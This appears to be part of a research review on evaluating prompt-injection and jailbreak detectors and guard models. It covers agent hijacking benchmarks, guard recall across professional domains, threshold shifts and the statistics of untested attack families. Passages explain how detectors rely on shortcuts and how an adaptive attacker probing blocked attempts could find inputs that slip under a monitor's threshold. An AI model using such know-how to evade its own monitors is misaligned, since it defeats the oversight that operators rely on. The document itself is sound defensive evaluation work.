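The embedding and word models clearly received enough information and failed because of their training data. The behavioural model scored only 0.741 even when trained on AgentDojo, so its features are weak there too. The result for the sequence model depends on how the data is split. When the test sessions had new attack goals instead of new user tasks, the detectors that don't read the text scored only 0.645 to 0.719.

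The result also depends on which sessions count as negatives. AgentDojo has another 4,987 sessions in which the attack failed. Including these as negatives raises the transferred sequence model's result from 0.513 to 0.645, because the detectors trained on AgentDrift give failed attacks lower scores than harmless sessions. An evaluator who included them could report some transfer, even though the detector still couldn't tell a hijacked session from a harmless one.

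AgentDrift and AgentDojo are both easy for a word-based detector. AgentDrift uses a different text template for each type of session. The token "2026", for example, occurs in 74% of harmless training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones. Removing all digits barely lowered the word model's AUROC, which means that many other tokens must also reveal the session type. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. But the same phrases occur in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the rule detects planted instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them.

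AlignmentCheck can't use these phrases directly because it doesn't receive the tools' outputs. Abbasi and colleagues think it may transfer because it judges whether an action serves the user, which is closer to hijacking itself, but their experiment can't establish that this is the reason. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so its prompt may suit that benchmark unusually well. AlignmentCheck does depend on informative tool names. Hiding all tool names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

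The experiment covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, the origin of their sessions, the construction of their attacks and their definition of a hijacked session, so the results don't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail.

### Good ranking with too many alarms

AlignmentCheck ranks sessions well, but that doesn't prevent low precision when attacks are rare. If 2% of sessions are attacks, the combined model's precision on AgentDrift is 7.6%. At the same attack rate, AlignmentCheck's standard decision rule with the Llama model has a precision of 9.6% on AgentDojo, where it flags 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flags 88.3% of the hijacked sessions and 3.8% of the harmless ones, which raises precision to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flags 31.3% of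 the negatives and its precision is 5.4%, so an operator couldn't have predicted the false-alarm rate on one benchmark from the rate on the other.

In the eleven earlier evaluations of agent detectors that the researchers audited, this problem is hard to see. Attacks or anomalies make up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varies the share. Six have neither a test on a second benchmark nor a within-target control, and the other five have only a partial version. None reports tool coverage for every test, and only one includes attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some work. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

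- report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for attack rates such as 1% to 10%;
- describe the harmless sessions behind each precision figure, and give false positive rates by type of session and recall by type of attack;
- report tool coverage for every test, and include a test with many new tools;
- set thresholds without using test data, and train with dropout if tools may be new;
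- include a simple word-based detector to show how much the text gives away, and vary clues that an attacker controls;
- accompany every test on a new benchmark with a within-target control, and state how they label failed attacks;
- test released monitors in the same way, using their standard decision rules.

### Guard models in professional domains

For guard models, a change of domain usually means different subjects and rules. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains. They also call the benchmark GuardSet-X, which distinguishes it from PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as companies' codes of conduct and bar associations' guidance on AI. For each rule, language models wrote examples that break it, then edited them as little as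 possible to make them harmless.

The paper's main results give recall and F1. As the benchmark has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the false positive rate can be estimated as

false positive rate ≈ 2·recall / F1 − recall − 1

The estimates can be several points off, because the published scores are averages over many categories. The table gives recall first, then the estimated false positive rate:

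| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 82% / 48% | 85% / 39% | 55% / 22% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 89% / 33% | 72% / 15% | 24% / 7% |
| Finance | 86% / 4% | 77% / 1% | 61% / 47% |
| Law | 74% / 11% | 64% / 3% | 66% / 67% |
| Education | 84% / 27% | 65% / 23% | 23% / 15% |
| Code generation | 55% / 17% | 50% / 33% | 29% / 20% |
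| Cybersecurity | 90% / 22% | 86% / 29% | 76% / 6% |

No domain was easy for every guard. Granite Guardian and WildGuard did best in finance, where Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly as many safe examples as unsafe ones. In law, Llama Guard 4 was no better than chance. Code generation was the hardest domain overall, and none of the 19 guards caught more than 56.1% of its unsafe examples. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 11% to 13% of unsafe examples on social media and less than 3% in every other domain.

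Upgrading a guard can also change which domains it covers. Recall on code generation rose from 7.5% with Llama Guard 3 8B to 29.0% with Llama Guard 4, but recall on violations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fell from 24.5% to 3.4%. An operator who upgraded for the newer guard's better average scores on social media could lose most of the coverage of privacy rules.

### Unfamiliar rules or unfamiliar vocabulary?

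Kang and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian does well in human resources, finance and education because the language in those domains is formal, and that a guard based on GPT-4o does well on social media because the model is suited to informal text. They didn't test this explanation, and their recall figures don't support it well. Granite Guardian 3B catches 82% to 87% of the unsafe social media examples, about the same share as in the formal domains. Its F1 is lower on social media because of false alarms.

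Differences between rules within one setting are often larger. On Instagram, the average F1 of the 19 guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. These are the results for two of Microsoft's workplace rules, each with 30 unsafe and 30 safe examples:

| Guard model | Recall, workplace violence | Recall, substance abuse and fitness for duty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 7% |
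| ShieldGemma 9B | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-based guard | 100% | 27% |

All three guards flagged at most one of the 30 safe examples for either rule. The two rules share an employer and a setting, but threatening a colleague would count as harmful almost anywhere, while coming to work drunk mainly breaks an employer's rules. Kang and colleagues ran the guards with their default settings, so some of the misses are probably correct under a guard's own definition of harm.

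Vocabulary also seems to matter. The safe examples keep most of the words of the unsafe ones, so a guard that reacts to the subject will flag both. In law, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall, 86.6%, but its F1 was 62.2, below the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything. Its high recall therefore doesn't show that it recognises violations of legal ethics.

Giving the guard the organisation's rules would remove the disagreement about what counts as harmful. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well language models and guards apply rules supplied with the conversation. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has independent rules, the next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expresses similar rules in invented terms and concepts. A model had to name every broken rule, usually five to seven of them, without a single error.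 The table gives the share of cases with a perfect answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B:

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | Safeguard, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
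| Invented terms | 33.0 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 12.1% | 8.0% |

Perfect answers get rarer as policies get longer, even if a model judges each rule just as accurately. If its errors are independent and it judges a fraction a of the rules correctly, it gets all K rules right in a^K of cases. For GPT-5.5 with the whole policy, this implies a per-rule accuracy of about 96% on the first two types of policy and 94% on the third. Longer policies alone could therefore explain the drop from 54.0% to 35.3%.

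When GPT-5.5 was given one rule at a time, the same calculation puts its error rate at about 2% per rule for policies with exceptions and 6% for those with invented terms, although the conversations were the same. This suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary makes rules harder to apply. But the rewriting also introduced new concepts, and a different language model wrote each type of policy, so vocabulary may not explain the whole increase.

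Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched keywords without checking what the conversation meant. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had rejected it or attributed it to someone else. A guard can make this mistake even when the domain and rules are familiar.

Developers can discourage keyword matching by labelling the same text under different rules, as *SingGuard* does in its training data. A message that breaks the full policy may be allowed under a narrower rule, so its words alone can't determine the label. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that training on varied policies helped its guard in domains where earlier guard models did poorly, which also suggests that unfamiliar rules cause part of the loss. To separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from that of writing style for a particular guard, an evaluator could test the same messages under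 two policies, then test one rule on formal and informal messages.

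## What does a good in-domain score entitle one to conclude?

A good in-domain score supports some conclusions about inputs like those in the test, but it doesn't measure performance on inputs that differ from the detector's training data, where most of the failures so far happened.

Suppose a bank tests a detector on 400 attacks and the detector flags 388 of them, a recall of 97%. The bank can expect about the same recall in use if three conditions hold:

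- The 400 attacks are independent random draws from the attacks the bank receives.
- The bank chose the threshold before it saw the results and keeps it afterwards.
- The mix of attacks stays the same.

The remaining uncertainty is sampling error. For a recall r measured on n attacks, the standard error is √(r·(1 − r)/n), which is 0.85 points here. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.7 points either way.

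Attack collections often break the first condition because they contain many versions of the same template. If the 400 attacks are 100 templates in four versions each, and the detector treats all versions of a template alike, the test effectively has only 100 attacks and the margin grows to 3.3 points.

Conclusions from small samples of harmless inputs are even less certain. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in BELLS-O, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of doing the same. If 1% of inputs were attacks, Qwen3Guard's recall of 94.9% would give a precision of 100% at a false positive rate of 0%, but 49% at a rate of 1%.

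An in-domain test is also useful for regression testing, where the same test is repeated after every update. If recall drops from 97% to 80%, something has broken. For example, the software may have started cutting off long messages. But an unchanged score doesn't show that recall on other kinds of attack has stayed the same.

Finally, a good score shows that the detector's inputs contain enough information to separate the test attacks from the harmless test inputs. This information may be a shortcut, such as the layout of an email.

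### When some of the attacks are new

Suppose the bank's detector keeps its recall r on the attack families in the test, but a share u of the attacks now belongs to families nobody has tested. If x is the recall on those, then

overall recall = (1 − u)·r + u·x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, overall recall lies between (1 − u)·r and (1 − u)·r + u. With r = 0.97 and u = 0.2, that is between 0.776 and 0.976.

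The width of this range is u, whatever the value of r, so raising r from 0.97 to 0.99 moves both ends up by 1.6 points without narrowing the range. If the bank needs a guaranteed overall recall of 90% with r = 0.97, at most 7.2% of attacks can belong to untested families.

Evidence about x narrows the range. If the bank had good reason to think that x is between 0.3 and 0.7, overall recall would be between 0.836 and 0.916. The bank could also assume that new attacks resemble old ones, but then the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

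The bank can't safely estimate u from the detector's own alerts, because they leave out the attacks it misses. If u is 0.2 and the detector catches 97% of known attacks but only 10% of new ones, it flags 79.6% of all attacks, and the new attacks it flags are 2% of all attacks. New families would then make up 2.5% of the bank's true alerts, although they make up 20% of its attacks.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose the false positive rate was 1% in the test, and a fifth of the harmless inputs are now of a new kind, perhaps because the bank has opened its assistant to business customers. The overall false positive rate could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. If 1% of inputs are attacks and recall is still 97%, the worst case would cut precision from 49% to 4.5%.

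### Two detectors with the same score

A larger in-domain test would not narrow these ranges. For any detector A trained and tested on English messages, we can define a detector B that gives the same verdict as A on every English message and the opposite verdict on every other message. A and B get the same score on every English test, however large. If A is right about every message in other languages, B misses all the attacks among them and flags all the harmless ones.

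Nobody would build B on purpose, and ordinary training tends to find simpler rules. This is a good reason to expect failures less extreme than B's, but it is an assumption about the training method, and the test score provides no evidence for it.

Ordinary training may also produce detectors that agree in-domain and differ elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights. Models with similar in-domain scores behaved differently on tests that departed from the training data. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language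 processing and prediction from health records.

Similarly, two of Fomin's probes had nearly equal cross-validation scores, but one caught almost all of the InjecAgent attacks and the other caught none. The two probes read different models, however.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, where the best in-domain model has to use a shortcut. In one example, doctors had drawn in ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Their judgment may have relied on information missing from the photo, so a model that ignored the ink would do worse on the test data. But the lesions the model was meant to diagnose would have no ink around them.

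A developer can look for the difference by training the same detector with ten seeds and testing all ten on a new kind of attack. If recall varies widely among them, the training data did not determine how the detector would treat that attack, and the developer may be able to pick a better version without losing in-domain performance. If all ten fail in the same way, a structural conflict is more likely, though the training method may also lead to the same bad rule each time.

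### A bound on the error in a new domain

With some information about the new inputs, it is possible to limit how badly a detector can do on them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on another person's. They call the training domain the source and the new domain the target. For every detector h in a given class, such as all linear probes on one layer, they prove that

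ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the detector's error rates on source and target inputs. The developer can estimate ε_S(h) from an ordinary in-domain test.

Two detectors from the class may disagree at different rates on source inputs and on target inputs. The distance d between the two domains is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair in the class.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint detector h\*, the detector in the class for which this sum is lowest.

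The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on target inputs.
2. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs.
3. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so this rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) is λ.

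Developers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies 5% of each, the estimate of d is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Strictly, the classifier should come from a larger class, made up of the disagreements between pairs of detectors, so an ordinary classifier will usually underestimate d. Even with this estimate, a source error of 3% would give a bound on the target error of at least 93%, which is too loose to be useful.

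This is probably usual for attack datasets, since Fomin's classifier identified the correct dataset out of 18 for at least 89% of prompts. But a detector can still do well when the distance is large, because the bound only limits the worst case. The Llama-3.1-8B probe, for example, did very well on InjecAgent without having trained on it.

Estimating d from a sample adds another term to the bound. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, this term is about 11 at 95% confidence under the formula in Ben-David and colleagues. Error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 260 million inputs from each domain.

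The distance can still be a useful rough guide. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) took detectors of AI-written text trained on one language model's writing and tested them on another's. The detectors tended to do better when a simple classifier had more trouble telling the two models' writing apart, with a correlation of 0.755.

### Why the last term needs labels

Suppose a pharmacy and a school receive the same messages, and 10% of them ask about doses of medicine. The pharmacy considers these questions harmless, but the school wants to flag them. A detector that makes no mistakes at the pharmacy will be wrong about 10% of messages at the school.

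The distance between the two domains is zero, because the messages are identical. The whole 10% comes from λ, since any single detector must be wrong about every dose question at either the pharmacy or the school. Unlabelled messages can't reveal this, however many there are, so someone has to find out how the school would label them.

If the school assumes that λ is small, it assumes that one detector in the class could do well in both places, which is much of what it wants to find out. Several guard models in professional domains faced this problem because the benchmark's rules differed from the models' own definitions of harm.

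The bound also limits only the error, which can be low even for a detector that misses every attack if attacks are rare.

### Does a better in-domain score mean better results elsewhere?

The bound allows for the worst case, but results on new data may be more regular in practice. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each model's accuracy on data from the training source with its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the models fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1.

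For 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a line relating in-domain accuracy to accuracy on a newly collected test set explained 99.7% of the variation in the latter. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98.4%. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but the models that did better in-domain also did better there. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on a probit scale, in-domain accuracies of 97% and 99% correspond to 90.6% and 94.8% on the new data.

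One exception was Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy on samples from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined Camelyon17 more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks many times, varying the seed and the number of passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they also trained versions that had to rely on different features. They found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five other datasets.

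Choosing a detector by its in-domain score can favor one that relies on a shortcut and does worse on new data. Suppose one detector uses only a content signal and is right 90% of the time both in-domain and on new data. Another uses only a formatting cue and is right 98% of the time in-domain but 30% of the time on new data. Selecting by in-domain score would pick the second detector.

Teney and colleagues also show how an experiment can miss the inverse relationship. It disappeared when they kept only models with the same amount of training and plotted all ten networks together. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, and neither tested attack detectors.

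### What later work adds

Four studies from 2025 make it harder to rely on the straight line:

- Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears because most popular benchmarks don't include shifts that make a shortcut harmful. They derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on shortcuts, and the line disappears when those conditions hold.
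- Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched inside benchmarks that show the line. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse.
- Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation.
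- Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found that success on one new dataset is not a reliable sign of success on another.

A detector's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on a subset of inputs falls. Suppose 30% of new inputs are of an unusual kind. The old detector correctly classifies 90% of the ordinary inputs and 60% of the unusual ones, and its replacement correctly classifies 95% and 52%. Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 82.1%, although the new detector is worse on the unusual inputs.

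A search through enough subsets will find some negative correlations by chance, so it matters whether the subsets make sense. MIT EECS, the department of several of the researchers, reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. The researchers also examined hate-speech detection, which is closer to a guard model's work.

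Boglioni and colleagues trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model was right 96.1% of the time on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, a similar dataset. On PAWS, which tests paraphrases, it was right 49.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether a model that does better than expected on one new dataset does so on others. For each stage of training, they predicted the accuracy on each new dataset from the in-domain accuracy, subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy, and correlated these differences between datasets. Some pairs of datasets were positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. They studied only this one task, with few training examples, so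 detectors trained on more varied data may be more consistent.

Some recent evidence also supports using in-domain performance as a guide. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's in-domain loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was a better guide to its loss on unfamiliar data than measures of its internal geometry were. But this finding only compares in-domain loss with those other measures, and it concerns text prediction rather than classification.

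It seems unwise to assume that the straight line holds for attack detectors, because their training data often contains strong shortcuts. For example, the agent detectors that performed best with familiar tools performed worst in new domains.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check, without labels for the new data, whether models' accuracies on familiar and new data fall on a line. It compares how often pairs of models agree with each other on each kind of data. If the agreement rates fall on a line, the accuracies should fall on about the same line, which a developer can then use to estimate accuracy on the new data. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy on new data fail when the shift involves groups with strong spurious correlations, which is when a developer of attack detectors would most need them.

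### Stronger claims and the assumptions they need

People often draw stronger conclusions from an in-domain score than an estimate for the same mix of inputs. Each of them needs a further assumption:

| Claim about new inputs | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Detector A is still better than detector B | The change doesn't hurt A so much more than B that their order reverses |
| Recall is still 97% | The same share of the new attacks scores above the threshold |
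| The old threshold still works | The scores of both attacks and harmless inputs stay in about the same place |
| The detector will recognise unfamiliar inputs as unfamiliar | Its scores or activations on them differ clearly from those on familiar inputs |
| An attacker who adapts can't get past it | Every input that would achieve the attacker's aim, and that the attacker could find, scores above the threshold |

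None of the first three claims implies another. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs are normally distributed around 0 and those of attacks around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, recall is 84% and the false positive rate is 2.3%. If all scores in a new domain are 1.5 lower, the AUROC is still 0.983, but recall falls to 31%. If only the harmless scores rise, recall stays the same and the false positive rate increases.

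The fourth claim matters to operators who plan to send unfamiliar inputs to a person. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well standard methods could use 56 image classifiers to recognise images from outside their training data. Performance on this task tended to improve with in-domain accuracy up to about 76%, then declined in more accurate models. Detectors may behave differently, but an operator shouldn't take high in-domain accuracy as evidence that a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs.

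Concluding that a detector is secure against an attacker who adapts requires the strongest assumption. Such an attacker can send only new kinds of attack, which makes u equal to 1 in the mixture formula, so overall recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Miller and colleagues give a mathematical reason why results on ordinary new data don't carry over to this case. In their simplified model, the straight line appears if the data shifts in a random direction independent of the classifier, but it can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, a random shift typically changes the score only 1/64 (1/√4096) as much as a shift of the same size aimed at lowering it. A real attacker has to write text and can't set the activations directly, so the advantage may be smaller. But an attacker who sees which attempts get blocked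 can learn something about which direction lowers the score.

### What a failed transfer does not show

A detector's failure on a new kind of attack doesn't show that every detector using the same inputs would fail. The failure may come from the training data, the threshold, the evaluator's definition of harm or an unlucky seed. On Camelyon17, some models scored 50% on samples from the new hospital, while others with the same in-domain accuracy reached 95%. A researcher who trained only one of the 50% models might have wrongly concluded that tumours in those samples were impossible to recognise.

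Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure, but only about the training method that failed, not about other training sets or kinds of detector. Suppose a share q of random seeds produces a detector that transfers. After one failure, q could still be as high as 95% by the usual 5% standard, because a failure would then have a 5% chance of occurring. After ten independent failures, q is probably below 26%.

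Teney and colleagues likewise note that the inverse relationship they found doesn't limit what is achievable on Camelyon17, because methods that use more knowledge of the task do better on both the familiar hospitals and the new one. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, at least one model did better than chance on each dataset. On PAWS, where OPT performed at chance, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right 69.6% of the time.

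A large λ would justify a stronger negative conclusion, that no detector in the class does well in both domains. But measuring λ requires labels from the target domain, and the conclusion applies only to that class of detectors. For example, the pharmacy and the school can't share a detector that reads only the messages, but each could have its own perfect detector, or they could share one that also receives the organisation's rules.

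## How should coverage be measured and reported?

Evaluators have to test a detector on each kind of attack to find out how well it catches that kind. The result also depends on how they group the attacks, set the threshold and summarise the figures, so they should make these choices before seeing any scores.

### Choosing the slices

Evaluators should write down their slices before the test. If they choose slices after seeing the errors, they can nearly always find one on which the detector did badly, or drop one that spoils the result.

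They also have to decide how finely to divide the attacks. Conventional security teams have the same problem with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Many show their coverage as a heatmap that colours a technique green if they have a rule labelled with it. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) similarly counted how many rules in four public collections covered each technique.

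*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a newer MITRE method that counts implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task in Windows with PowerShell, from the command line or by editing the registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's coverage of that technique is 2/8, although its heatmap may show the technique as covered. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the part of MITRE that developed the method, found such gaps in a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, even though technique coverage was high.

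The method also rates each signal a rule relies on by its robustness (how hard it is for an intruder to avoid) and its precision (how well it separates attacks from normal activity). A rule that searches for the marker "[DAN]" would have high precision but very little robustness.

Jailbreak evaluations can use the same idea. "Role-play" is a label like an ATT&CK technique, and a detector that recognises one famous role-play template shouldn't get credit for the whole family. But a count such as 2/8 leaves out implementations nobody has catalogued and gives common and rare ones equal weight. MITRE's software determines what a rule can detect by analysing the rule itself, but that isn't practical for a trained classifier, so an evaluator has to run the classifier on examples of each implementation.

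### What the detector may have seen in training

For each slice, the evaluator should record whether the detector's training data could contain the same prompts, templates, datasets or attack family. For many commercial detectors, the evaluator will have to record this as "unknown".

Overlap between training and test data can be easy to miss. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes on MSSBench, a benchmark of requests paired with photos. Each photo appears with several requests and always has the same label. When the researchers split the data so that no request appeared in both training and test sets, but photos could, a probe caught 88.0% of the unsafe cases. When they kept the photos separate too, it caught 29.9%. In the first split, 58.5% of the benchmark's records reused a training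 photo, and looking up the image file's size was enough to get every test label right.

### One threshold for every slice

The evaluator should choose the threshold on separate data and keep it for every slice, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki recommend for agent detectors. Resetting it on each test set can help compare detectors, but the results won't show how well a detector would perform for an operator who uses one threshold.

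Take the earlier example of harmless scores around 0 and attack scores around 3 (both with a standard deviation of 1), but with the threshold raised from 2 to 2.33. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33) = 1%

recall = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3) = 75%

A new domain might raise or lower every score by 1, for instance because its messages are longer. The threshold stays at 2.33:

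| Scores in the new domain | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC | Precision if 1% of inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 | 43% |
| All higher by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 | 9% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | 90% |

The AUROC within the domain stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. In the second row, an evaluator who tested only attacks would think the detector had improved. In the third row, an operator who looked only at the alarms would find nearly all of them real, but wouldn't see that the detector missed almost two thirds of the attacks.

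Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found shifts of this kind in detectors that read a model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on which of four models it was reading. Because they set the threshold with only 200 prompts, chance could have raised the rate above 5%, but only to about 9%.

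Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts lowered the false positive rate to 3.2–5.4%. It also cut MTK's average recall over twelve attack families on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier recall had therefore depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

A threshold that raises no false alarms in calibration can still raise them on new kinds of input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models in calibration. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, raising the threshold to this level had also reduced recall from 11 of 19 cases to 1.

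A new threshold can't fix a detector that no longer reliably ranks attacks above harmless inputs. When Zhang and colleagues moved their probes from MSSBench to another image benchmark, VSCBench, the false positive rate was between 55.0% and 79.5%, against a target of 5%. Resetting the threshold on harmless VSCBench examples brought the rate back to about 5%. But across transfers in both directions, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.67 and average recall stayed between 6.4% and 14.4%. Even thresholds chosen with the test labels raised average recall to at most 14.8%, whereas probes trained on the target benchmark reached 34.4% to 88.9%.

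Reporting each slice's AUROC next to its rates at the fixed threshold helps separate these problems. But a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall, as the first Prompt Guard did. On SAA, a jailbreak that adds a template and an optimised suffix to a request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-2 but caught 11.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6% it caught all of them, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. Evaluators should therefore report recall at two or three false positive rates. At a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors Tehabsim and colleagues tested averaged more than 41.6% recall over the twelve families on any model.

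### How many inputs does a slice need?

Suppose a detector catches all n attacks in a slice. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 attacks, m is 9.5%, so a detector that catches all 30 could still miss almost one attack in ten. With 300 attacks, m is 1.0%. A quick estimate of m is 3/n.

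The calculation assumes independent attacks. The 500 SAA prompts in the MTK test all contained the same harmful request with different suffixes, so they could not show how the detector would treat other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts, about the same share as before, and 93.5% once the researchers removed the suffixes. These results showed that MTK had missed the original prompts because of how the attack was constructed, not because of the request they shared.

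Evaluators also need enough harmless inputs to set the threshold. If they set it so that a share q of m independent harmless inputs scores above it, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With a 5% target, 200 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit is 14.6%. Reducing the second term to one percentage point takes about 18,400 inputs. The formula holds for any distribution of scores, so the actual error will usually be smaller. The formula applies only to harmless inputs from the same source, and it doesn't limit the share of attacks the detector misses.

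Using more test prompts does not remove the variation between versions of a detector. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only MTK's reference prompts, its recall on SAA with Mistral-7B ranged from 0% to 100%. The published version ranked first by average AUROC among 50 random versions for three of the four models, and second for the other. Anyone who builds MTK with a different random draw of reference prompts should therefore expect somewhat worse results, and evaluators should report the range over several draws.

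### Weak spots that arise by chance

Few evaluators can collect 300 attacks for every slice, so most will have many small slices. Some of these will look weak by luck.

Suppose a detector's true recall is 90% in all of 50 slices, and each slice has 30 attacks. The chance that it misses six or more attacks in a given slice is 7.3%. The evaluator should expect three or four slices with a measured recall of 80% or less, and about two with a perfect score, although the detector is equally good in all of them. An evaluator who sees a weak slice among many small ones should test it again on new attacks before looking for a cause.

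Pooling the slices gives a much more precise figure. The 1,500 attacks together would have a margin of about 1.5 points either way, but pooling also hides any real differences. A hierarchical estimate is a compromise that moves each slice's result towards the average:

estimate = average + w·(measured recall − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s² is the variance that sampling alone would produce in that slice, roughly r·(1 − r)/n, where r is the average recall. τ² is the variance of true recall between slices, which the evaluator can estimate by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of measured recall.

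If average recall is 90% and true recall varies between slices with a standard deviation of 5 points, w is 0.45 for a slice with 30 attacks, and a measured recall of 80% gives an estimate of 85.5%. With 300 attacks, w is 0.89 and the same measured recall gives an estimate of 81.1%.

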